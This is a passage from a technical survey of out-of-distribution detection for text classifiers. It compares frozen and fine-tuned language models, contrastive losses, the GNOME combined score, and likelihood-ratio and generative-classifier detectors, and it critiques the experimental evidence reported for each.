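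A badly chosen threshold could cause such a collapse even if the embeddings separated known and unknown questions well. Zhou, Liu and Qiu set their LOF threshold using only known classes and acknowledge that they cannot find the best value this way. AUROC would show whether the embeddings or the threshold failed, but neither paper reports it for this method. The method's advantage on StackOverflow remains uncertain until someone reruns it with both measures.

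### Work since 2025

Later work kept the idea that a class may need several clusters but used a different loss. In *Watch the Neighbors*, Mou, He and colleagues (2022) used a nearest-neighbour contrastive loss to help group unknown requests into new intents, reasoning that preserving variety within known classes reduces overfitting to them.

Xu, Kang and Lü also reject the assumption of one compact region per intent, but they do no contrastive training themselves. They take embeddings from an unmodified MiniLM, which has 22 million parameters. For each known intent, they find two cluster centres and draw a boundary around each. The radius is the average distance from the centre to its texts, plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those distances. The detector accepts a request that falls inside any boundary.

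With half of the classes known, this method had an OOD F1 of 92.0 on CLINC150, 89.7 on StackOverflow and 88.2 on Banking77, the highest in Xu, Kang and Lü's comparison. However, they used some OOD examples to choose the width of the boundaries and did not test one centre per intent against two, so the benefit of the second centre is unknown. The complete system was also worse at handling supported requests. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 87.0% for ADB. Xu, Kang and Lü attribute this to the small models that classify accepted requests, though overly tight boundaries would have a similar effect.

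Other researchers still use contrastive losses, usually as one component of a larger system. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) describe two examples, CLAB and TCAB, which combine contrastive training with learned boundaries around each intent, but they object that such methods often require additional objectives or components. Their own system keeps two pretrained encoders fixed and trains only a classifier with about 1.5 million parameters, using artificial outliers. In *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) combine artificial outliers with contrastive training for networks of linked texts. A language model generates the outliers, and an energy-based contrastive loss separates them from the ID data.

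## Whether fine-tuning helps or harms detection

Contrastive losses improve on ordinary fine-tuning, but both change the pretrained model in ways that may make some OOD texts harder to detect. Fine-tuning on labels strengthens the features that separate the classes, but the loss does nothing to preserve the others. A sentiment classifier, for example, must represent praise and complaint but does not need to represent a review's length or source. Fine-tuning should therefore help a detector when OOD texts differ from the ID data in features that determine the label, and harm it when they differ only in other features. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether to fine-tune at all, depending on which kind of difference they mainly tested.

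### A frozen model against four fine-tuned ones

Uppaal and colleagues compared a frozen, pretrained RoBERTa-base with four fine-tuned versions. One used cross-entropy alone, and two used the supervised contrastive and margin-based losses. The fourth used task-adaptive pretraining, which continues the masked-word training for three passes over the ID texts before fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The table gives FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score, in percent.

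| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Supervised contrastive | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Image captions | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
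| 20 Newsgroups | HuffPost news | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150, unsupported | 0.0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 | n/a |
| HuffPost, some classes | HuffPost, other classes | 93.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 | n/a |

The frozen model detected OOD text better than the fine-tuned versions in every comparison between datasets. On RTE, it mistook none of the OOD texts for in-distribution text, while the best fine-tuned version mistook 24.8%. The model fine-tuned with the margin-based loss came close to the frozen model on three sources, but only with the Mahalanobis score. Its FPR95 on image captions was 0.5% with that score and 85.1% with kNN.

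The order reversed when the OOD texts came from new classes in the same news collection. There the frozen model accepted almost everything. Its best result came from kNN, with an AUROC of 81.6, and supervised contrastive training raised this to 92.5. (The paper's main table prints identical figures for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training on this pair, so the table above takes both from the paper's separate pass-by-pass results.)

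Most of these figures come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues repeated two of the pairs three times and report stable results. But every average matches the single-run figure to three decimal places, which is unlikely for independently trained networks, so the repetition is weak evidence of stability.

### One cluster per domain or one per class

Uppaal and colleagues explain the reversal by how each model groups its embeddings. In the frozen model, the centres of the 20 newsgroups differed in direction by only 1.5 degrees on average, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own group. The groups therefore overlapped in a single cluster, and texts from other datasets formed separate clusters. After one pass of cross-entropy training, the newsgroup centres were about 90 degrees apart and a typical post was about 20 degrees from its own centre.

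A frozen model thus separates domains but not the classes within a domain. In the HuffPost test, OOD headlines were on average only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest class centre than ID headlines. One pass of cross-entropy training increased this gap to 12.2 degrees. The same training harms detection of text from another domain, because the classifier represents each input by the features that distinguish its known classes. A sentence from RTE then falls among the newsgroup clusters, usually between the ones it most resembles.

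The results also suggest that tighter classes are not enough for good detection. When Uppaal and colleagues trained on IMDB with the supervised contrastive loss, the average angle between a review and its class centre shrank from 19.2 degrees after the first pass to 4.2 after the tenth, and the two classes moved further apart. Yet FPR95 on SST-2 rose from 38.1% to 80.0%. SST-2 excerpts also express praise or complaint, so training that groups reviews by sentiment probably pulls the excerpts into the same groups.

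### When to stop training

A frozen model cannot classify the ID texts, so using one network for both classification and OOD detection requires some fine-tuning. Training only a new output layer on the frozen network was not enough. On 20 Newsgroups, it reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of full fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early instead, because detection often got worse as training went on. The table shows their results for cross-entropy training, again with the Mahalanobis score.

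| ID and OOD data | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, 1 pass | FPR95, 10 passes | Accuracy, 1 pass | Accuracy, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.4 | 25.4 | 61.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| HuffPost, new classes | 93.9 | 62.6 | 47.9 | 74.5 | 89.0 |

There is a strong case for stopping early on IMDB, where the nine passes after the first added 0.1 points of accuracy and more than doubled the share of OOD texts accepted. On 20 Newsgroups, most of the damage happened in the first pass, and stopping there would lower accuracy by nearly seven points. On the HuffPost classes, stopping after one pass would hurt both accuracy and detection, although kNN's FPR95 hardly changed between the first pass (48.1%) and the tenth (48.9%). Early stopping limits the harm on some tasks but cannot recover the frozen model's performance.

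### Eight tests separated by type of shift

Seven of the nine pairs in Uppaal and colleagues' comparison combine new classes with a new subject and style, so we cannot tell from them which difference the detector used. Chen and colleagues chose eight pairs in which one kind of shift dominates. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and tweets with Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, using each dataset once as ID and once as OOD. For semantic shift, they held out classes from HuffPost, CLINC150, ROSTD and AG News, another news collection. They used RoBERTa-base and averaged over five random seeds.

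| Training and score | Background, AUROC | Background, FPR95 | Semantic, AUROC | Semantic, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Mahalanobis | 93.3 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 |
| Frozen, kNN | 92.7 | 28.7 | 78.7 | 63.9 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 33.9 |
| Cross-entropy, kNN | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 32.8 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis | 76.7 | 82.6 | 87.7 | 38.2 |
| Margin-based, Mahalanobis | 85.5 | 51.7 | 87.5 | 37.6 |

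Fine-tuning with cross-entropy roughly halved the share of new-class texts accepted but nearly tripled the share of background-shifted texts accepted. The margin-based loss partly reversed that increase, mainly on film reviews. With SST-2 as the ID data, it cut the share of IMDB reviews accepted from 91.3% to 32.6%, but the frozen model accepted only 0.01%. Neither contrastive loss improved on plain cross-entropy for new classes.

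The frozen model's weakness on new classes is partly due to the embedding the detector uses. Chen and colleagues mostly used the vector of the special first token. When they instead averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers, the frozen model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift. The fine-tuned model still did better on new classes, but its lead shrank from 37 points to 14.

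The trade-off also appeared with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, though their frozen versions were much weaker on background shift, with an FPR95 of about 60%. Size alone did not help, since RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base.

### What fine-tuning discards

To find out why detection deteriorated, Chen and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa at intervals while it learned to classify SST-2. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, on each copy's embeddings to predict a sentence's length and whether two adjacent words had been swapped, neither of which matters much for sentiment. As training went on, accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise, while both probes became less accurate and the detector got worse at recognising IMDB reviews.

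The loss of word-order information may also help explain why, in Baran's comparison of eight scores, detectors built on a fine-tuned news classifier often accepted headlines with shuffled words.

The probes establish only that the declines happened together. If the loss of pretrained features causes the harm, preserving those features should reduce it, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

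- An optimiser called RecAdam, which discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values, lowered FPR95 on background shift from 81.0% to 78.4%.
- A learning rate ten times higher for the output layer than for the rest of the network lowered it to 76.2%.
- Training the output layer alone before the whole network lowered it to 60.3%, but raised FPR95 on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%.

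All three results fit the explanation, although the best of them recovered less than half of the difference from the frozen model.

### Combining the two models

Since nobody knows in advance which kind of shift a system will meet, Chen and colleagues proposed using both models. Their score, GNOME, computes one Mahalanobis distance in the frozen model, $M_{\text{pre}}$, and one in the fine-tuned model, $M_{\text{ft}}$. It standardises each by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ID validation texts and takes the average:

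$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose the frozen distances of ID texts average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and the fine-tuned distances average 20 with a standard deviation of 5. A text from a new class has distances of 710 and 40. The standardised values are 0.2 and 4, which average to a score of 2.1, so the text is clearly unusual. A plain average of the two distances would be 375, compared with 360 for a typical ID text, a difference too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the frozen distances.

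GNOME had an FPR95 of 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift, slightly worse than the better of its two models in each case but far better than the other. Running two networks takes more computation, so Chen and colleagues also tested ensembles of fine-tuned models. Summing the Mahalanobis scores of five fine-tuned models still gave an FPR95 of 80.6% on background shift. GNOME's benefit therefore comes from the frozen model's different features rather than from the use of more networks.

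### How much of the success comes from text length

Uppaal and colleagues call frozen models "near-perfect" at detecting text from other domains. Text length also differs greatly between their datasets, which makes the task easier. The table gives FPR95 for the tests by Chen and colleagues, with the average number of tokens per text in brackets.

| ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Cross-entropy | GNOME |
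|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (19) | IMDB (230) | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB (230) | SST-2 (19) | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Tweets (17) | Wikipedia comments (68) | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Wikipedia comments (68) | Tweets (17) | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| HuffPost (30) | New classes (29) | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AG News (23) | New classes (21) | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| ROSTD (7) | Unsupported requests (7) | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
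| CLINC150 (8) | Unsupported requests (9) | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (289) | Six other tasks (10 to 48) | 0.0 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 (19) | Six other tasks (10 to 289) | 35.8 | 48.8 | 26.0 |

The frozen model was near-perfect only where the lengths differed most. Tweets and Wikipedia comments differ in length by a factor of four, and the model's FPR95 on that pair was 44.4% with one as the ID data and 73.7% with the other. The last two rows share five OOD sources. The frozen model accepted almost no texts from other tasks when the ID texts were long newsgroup posts, but more than a third when they were short film-review excerpts.

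Length cannot fully explain the frozen model's success, however. IMDB reviews are nearly as long as newsgroup posts, yet in the experiments by Uppaal and colleagues the frozen model accepted only 1.2% of them, so subject and style must have been enough to tell them apart. Still, IMDB was the only one of the seven sources from which the frozen model accepted any measurable share, as one would expect if length made the others easier to detect.

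Comparing ID and OOD texts of matched length would separate these cues, but neither study did so. Length is a legitimate sign of unfamiliar text when a system normally receives long documents. However, a detector that depends on it will miss unfamiliar documents of ordinary length. Arora's bag-of-words oracle separated many of the same datasets by vocabulary, but a detector that depends on vocabulary will similarly miss unfamiliar documents that use familiar words.

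GNOME has the limits of both models. On four of the eight single-shift tests, it accepted fewer than 15% of OOD texts as in-distribution, but on the other four it accepted more than half.

### Training a larger model to generate the label

A decoder-only model can classify a text by writing the name of the class, without an added classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest of their LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, in this way. Training maximises the probability of the label's $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ given the input $x$:

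$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices in each layer. The table gives FPR95 in percent, next to the results for their frozen models.

| ID data | Frozen 7B, Mahalanobis | Frozen 7B, cosine | Frozen 65B, Mahalanobis | Frozen 65B, cosine | Fine-tuned 7B, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned 7B, cosine |
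|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Banking intents | 56.8 | 58.7 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 14.7 |
| Travel intents | 68.0 | 73.8 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model was more effective for detecting new intents than using a frozen model nine times its size. Fine-tuning did almost no harm when the OOD texts came from other tasks. The frozen result on SST-2 also shows that a larger model can recognise other tasks without long ID texts, whereas frozen RoBERTa-large accepted 15.2% of OOD texts as ID in the same test.

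Fine-tuning mattered even more for scores based on the model's output. MSP for LLaMA uses the probability of the first token of each class name, but a frozen model often does not produce a class name. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, fine-tuning raised MSP's AUROC from 44.1 to 95.9.

The cosine score worked well with very few examples. When the 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on one text per newsgroup and the detector had one validation text per newsgroup, the cosine score had an AUROC of 99.1. The Mahalanobis score was at chance because a single text per class gives no estimate of how the class varies.

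Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMA with a classifier layer in place of its language-model output. The distance scores deteriorated as training progressed, as they had for RoBERTa, but they stayed stable when the model was trained to generate the label. With label generation, the embeddings still formed one cluster per class, but these clusters stayed separate from the OOD texts. This may be because generating a label resembles the pretraining task, so the network needs to change less.

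They conclude that generative fine-tuning solves the problem found in smaller models, but their evidence is narrower. They compared the two kinds of training only on SST-2, and they excluded IMDB from the OOD data because it has the same labels as SST-2. The far-OOD sources all came from other tasks, so the experiment did not test the pure background shifts on which fine-tuning harmed RoBERTa most. LoRA may also preserve more of the pretrained features than the full fine-tuning in the RoBERTa studies, so comparisons with those studies are uncertain.

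### The explanation by evenly spread embeddings

Liu and colleagues argue that the cosine score works well with LLaMA because its embeddings are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions, rather than anisotropic, meaning that they concentrate in a few. As evidence, they measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts from CLINC150. It was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings therefore point in nearly the same direction, and 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

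A large component shared by all the vectors affects the cosine score but not the Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the mean. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 because they share a large first component. If the mean of the data is (100, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. This difference between the scores fits the results with SST-2 as the ID data, where frozen RoBERTa-large had an FPR95 of 15.2% with the Mahalanobis score and 41.4% with cosine similarity.

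LLaMA's embeddings are more evenly spread than RoBERTa's, but that does not make them isotropic. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) notes that truly isotropic embeddings would have an average similarity of 0, and *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) describes values of 0.3 to 0.5 as still anisotropic. A large decoder does not guarantee a low value either. For single-token inputs, *Sticking to the Mean* reports an average of 0.26 for an embedding model built on Qwen2 and 0.74 for one built on Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters.

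Researchers also disagree about the cause of anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports anisotropy in models with different training objectives and in models for data other than text, and suggests that it may come from the architecture itself. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) identifies large Pythia models that have isotropic embeddings.

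Average cosine similarity is an incomplete measure. Adding the same large vector to every embedding, as in the example above, raises it without changing the variance. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts average similarity with IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is distributed over the dimensions. Distance-based detectors rely on clusters, so an even spread may not be desirable. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), earlier work has found that fully isotropic spaces are not always compatible with clustered representations.

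Liu and colleagues also use anisotropy to explain why fine-tuned RoBERTa-large did worse than LLaMA on banking requests, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 82.1 against 95.8. When "what's my account balance" was a supported request, RoBERTa usually accepted questions such as "what are my bills this month", while LLaMA generally rejected them. However, the two models also differ in size, training data and architecture. Subtracting the mean from RoBERTa's embeddings before computing cosine similarities would test the explanation more directly, but Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

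### Newer models

Publications from 2026 still report both benefits and harms from fine-tuning. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists the finding that fine-tuning on ID data can improve detection, while *Trust The Typical* describes a "fine-tuning paradox" in which adapting a model to its task damages the structure that detectors need.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer frozen models make fine-tuning unnecessary. They used three Qwen3 models, released in 2025, and fitted one Gaussian to the averaged token vectors without task labels. The table gives AUROC on CLINC150's unsupported requests and on Xu and colleagues' test, which separates SST film reviews from text for other tasks.

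| Frozen model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 95.1 |

Frozen embeddings improved with scale on requests that resemble the ID data, as they had with LLaMA. They did not improve on text from other tasks, where BERT remained slightly ahead of all three newer models.

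The choice of detector also mattered less with larger models. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion network on the frozen embeddings and uses it to test whether the density around a new embedding has a typical local shape. On the film-review test, the smallest Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 93.9 with the Mahalanobis score but 76.4 with ReSCOPED. With the largest model, the AUROCs were 95.1 and 94.9, respectively. Either detector can run on the embeddings of a user's request before the model generates a reply, and ReSCOPED added only about 5.4 milliseconds.

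Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen language models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their language results do not support the claim about labels, because the fine-tuned models they compared were trained on the text of the requests without the intent labels. RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on the intent labels reached an AUROC of 97.6 on CLINC150 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, about seven points above the largest frozen Qwen3 model. An operator with labelled requests would therefore do better to use them than to rely on a frozen model of this size.

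Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen3 itself, and in their benchmark Xiao and Fan also applied detectors to embeddings from fixed models. So neither study can show whether fine-tuning a newer model on its task still makes background shifts harder to detect.

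## Likelihood ratios and class-conditional language models

Fine-tuning a language model changes both its embeddings and the probabilities it assigns to texts. For example, a model fine-tuned on bank customers' requests gives such requests a higher probability than its pretrained base does. A likelihood ratio measures this change by comparing the probabilities that the two models give the same text. A large increase suggests that the text resembles the fine-tuning data. The base model is needed for comparison because the fine-tuned model can also give a high probability to text unlike that data.

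### Why raw probability misleads

Raw probability favours short texts, which can badly mislead a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested raw probability from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with newsgroup posts as ID data and film-review excerpts as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.8 out of 100, meaning that the excerpts almost always received a higher probability than the posts. Perplexity corrects for length, but stock phrases and repeated words also lower it.

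Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the problem with a standard formula. If texts come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-probability under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how poorly the model fits $Q$, and the entropy $H(Q)$ measures how unpredictable the texts are even for a perfect model. Suppose ID requests have an entropy of 40 and a divergence of 2, so their average log-likelihood is −42. OOD greetings have an entropy of 10 and a divergence of 20, so theirs is −30. The model assigns the greetings a higher log-likelihood on average, even though it fits them much worse.

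The problem persists in recent work. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from reports that flow models, which compute exact densities, assign higher likelihood to most OOD data than to ID data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in deciding whether a text was in a model's pretraining data. A high probability may mean that the model saw the text, or only that the text is predictable.

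### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an LSTM on DNA sequences from known bacteria and used its probabilities to detect bacteria discovered later, with an AUROC of only 62.6. The probabilities depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, and unrelated bacteria can have similar proportions.

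Their solution assumes that an input has two independent parts, a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$. "Semantic" here means specific to the ID data, whereas Arora and colleagues use it for features that vary with the label. Let $p_\theta$ be the model of the ID data and $p_0$ a background model. With higher scores meaning more likely OOD, the likelihood-ratio score is

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \log\frac{p_0(x_B)}{p_\theta(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_0(x_S)}{p_\theta(x_S)}$$

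If both models predict the background equally well, the first term is zero and only the semantic term remains. In a language model, each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a token to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to the score.

One example pairs a model fine-tuned on banking requests with its pretrained base. Text A might be a request to reverse an overdraft fee, and text B a polite thank-you.

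| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, fine-tuned model | −20 | −12 |
| Log-probability, base model | −35 | −11 |
| Likelihood-ratio score | −15 | 1 |

Under the fine-tuned model, B is about 3,000 times more probable than A ($e^8$), so B looks more familiar by raw probability. But fine-tuning multiplied A's probability by about 3.3 million ($e^{15}$) and cut B's to roughly a third, so A looks familiar and B slightly suspicious by the likelihood ratio.

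Without a pretrained base model, Ren and colleagues trained the background model on corrupted copies of the ID data, typically replacing each letter at random with a probability of 10% to 20%. This destroys specific patterns but keeps much of the overall composition. With extra regularisation, the ratio raised the AUROC on DNA from 62.6 to 75.5. The effect was larger on images, where a model trained on photographs of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher probability than clothing. Its AUROC was 8.9, and the ratio raised this to 99.4. They chose the settings using OOD data separate from the test set. A deployed system might not have such data, but they also report that simulated outliers can be used instead.

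The entropy formula gives another reason why the ratio works. Both models face the same texts, so $H(Q)$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[s_{\text{LR}}(x)] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0)$$

If the background model has a divergence of 12 on the ID requests and 3 on the greetings, the average scores are 2 − 12 = −10 for the requests and 20 − 3 = 17 for the greetings, so the greetings correctly score higher.

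However, the likelihood ratio still depends on text length. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives an example in which a general model assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while a model of the target domain assigns 0.05 to tokens of ID texts and 0.01 to tokens of OOD texts. Each token then adds log 2 to an ID text's score and log 10 to an OOD text's. A ten-token ID text scores 6.93 and a three-token OOD text scores 6.91, so the detector can't tell them apart. Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives 0.69 for the ID text and 2.30 for the OOD text.

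### Modelling the text given its label

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, brought the ratio to digital assistants. They also replaced the ordinary classifier, which estimates $p(y\mid x)$, with a generative classifier, which estimates the probability of the text given each label, $p(x\mid y)$. Summing over the labels gives the probability of the text itself:

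$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, y)$$

An ordinary classifier must divide a probability of 1 among its labels, but a generative classifier can give a text a low probability under every label. Suppose an assistant supports weather and alarm requests, which are equally common, and a user asks for the height of the Eiffel Tower. The question has a probability of $10^{-18}$ under the weather label and $10^{-21}$ under the alarm label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a weather request is 0.999. But if a typical weather request has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the weather label, the question is a million times less probable than that, and a detector can flag it.

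Gangal and colleagues used an LSTM that takes the label as an extra input when predicting each word, and tested it on ROSTD and SNIPS. To build ROSTD, they showed English speakers examples of each supported intent and asked them to write requests that matched none. Two other people checked each request, and a third settled disagreements. After this review, about 4,590 OOD requests remained. For SNIPS, they held out some intents so that the rest covered about 75% of the training data.

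The background model was a second LSTM, trained on requests with half of the words replaced at random. The table shows results for the version that draws replacement words in proportion to the square root of their frequency. False alarms are the share of supported requests flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD requests.

| Score | ROSTD, AUROC | ROSTD, false alarms | SNIPS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
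| MSP | 70.8 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Classifier output compared with class frequencies | 95.8 | 21.3 | 94.5 |
| Language model, probability | 95.4 | 18.9 | 81.7 |
| Language model, ratio | 96.4 | 20.1 | 92.7 |
| Generative classifier, probability | 97.4 | 10.9 | 85.2 |
| Generative classifier, ratio | 98.2 | 7.4 | 94.2 |

The generative classifier with the likelihood ratio did best on ROSTD. Its lead over MSP overstates its advantage over the ordinary classifier, because a different score from that same classifier reached 95.8. Under that score, a request is more likely to be out-of-distribution when its predicted probabilities resemble the overall class frequencies, which helps when some intents are much more common than others. On SNIPS, the same score matched the generative classifier. Drawing replacement words by plain frequency raised the generative classifier to 95.8 on SNIPS, but results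 varied by several points between splits.

A poor background model can make the likelihood ratio worse than probability alone. In Gangal and colleagues' results for the simple language model on ROSTD, using the ratio raised false alarms from 18.9% to 20.1% with the best type of noise, and to 36.7% and 42.2% with the other two, which also lowered the AUROC. These results contradict their statement that the ratio always beat probability alone.

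It is also unclear why conditioning on the label helped. A perfect generative classifier and a perfect language model would give every text the same $p(x)$, so the rise from 95.4 to 97.4 must come from how these networks learned. The label may have made the text easier for a small LSTM to model, in which case a much larger model would gain less from it.

### Limits found on images

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that the class label had very little effect on the probability that class-conditional models assigned to an image. Knowing which of $C$ equally common classes an image belongs to can raise its log-probability by at most $\log C$ on average. For ten classes this is 2.3, while the log-probability of an image has a magnitude in the thousands.

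Training for probability alone therefore does little to make a model represent the class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such a model classified only 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the probability estimates worse. Even then, a photograph paired with the wrong label did not look like an outlier, because the wrong label changed the log-probability by much less than the ordinary variation between photographs.

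Fetaya and colleagues also tested their detector on blends of two images from different classes, such as a cat and a lorry, which it should reject. With photographs, it accepted every blend from all 1,179 pairs, at a threshold that rejected about a fifth of real photographs. With handwritten digits, it accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. When they placed the digits on photographic backgrounds, the detector failed again, although the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly. The cause was therefore variation unrelated to the class, which dominates the probability of a photograph.

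These results may apply less to short requests. ROSTD's requests average about seven words, so the label's contribution of up to 2.5 ($\log 12$) is a noticeable part of the total. A newsgroup post of several hundred words is more like a photograph, since most of its wording has little to do with its group. Generative classifiers' success on assistant requests is therefore weak evidence that they would work on long documents.

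### A fine-tuned model and its own base

Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a pretrained language model as a ready-made background model. Their score is the ratio defined above, with the pretrained model as $p_0$ and its fine-tuned version as $p_\theta$. Ideally, $p_0$ would be the true OOD distribution, but that is unknown, so they substitute a model of human language in general. This is a much better guess than the one implied by raw probability, which amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are random strings.

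They tested three 2023 models, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and fine-tuned them without labels. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the last column, the first three results come from Uppaal's frozen RoBERTa, and the other three come from a classifier trained on intent labels, as in Podolskiy's work.

| ID data | OOD data | Raw probability | Ratio | Mahalanobis |
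|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 6.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 75.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| ROSTD | Unsupported requests | 96.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | Two held-out intents | 91.2 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 82.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

The ratio detected far-OOD texts nearly perfectly, but so did a frozen RoBERTa with about one-sixtieth of the parameters. The comparison with raw probability also overstates the ratio's advantage, since it omits perplexity, which would have removed much of the length effect. IMDB is the most informative of the three far-OOD sources because its reviews are nearly as long as newsgroup posts.

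On near-OOD requests, the ratio beat the other label-free methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, including Gangal's. Labels still made a large difference on CLINC150, where the ratio had an FPR95 of 38.4%, compared with 9.2% for the labelled Mahalanobis score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 150 intents give a classifier unusually rich information. Strong label-free detection may not require fine-tuning, since Barkley and colleagues report it with embeddings from frozen Qwen3 models on language tasks that include CLINC150.

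The method needs few extra resources if the operator has already fine-tuned a model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, typically for 10 to 20 epochs. They ran the smaller models on GPUs with 24 or 32 GB of memory and the 13-billion-parameter model on GPUs with 80 GB. Scoring a text takes one forward pass through each version of the model, and the operator needs token probabilities from both. With LoRA, the two versions share the original weights, so the operator doesn't have to store a second full copy.

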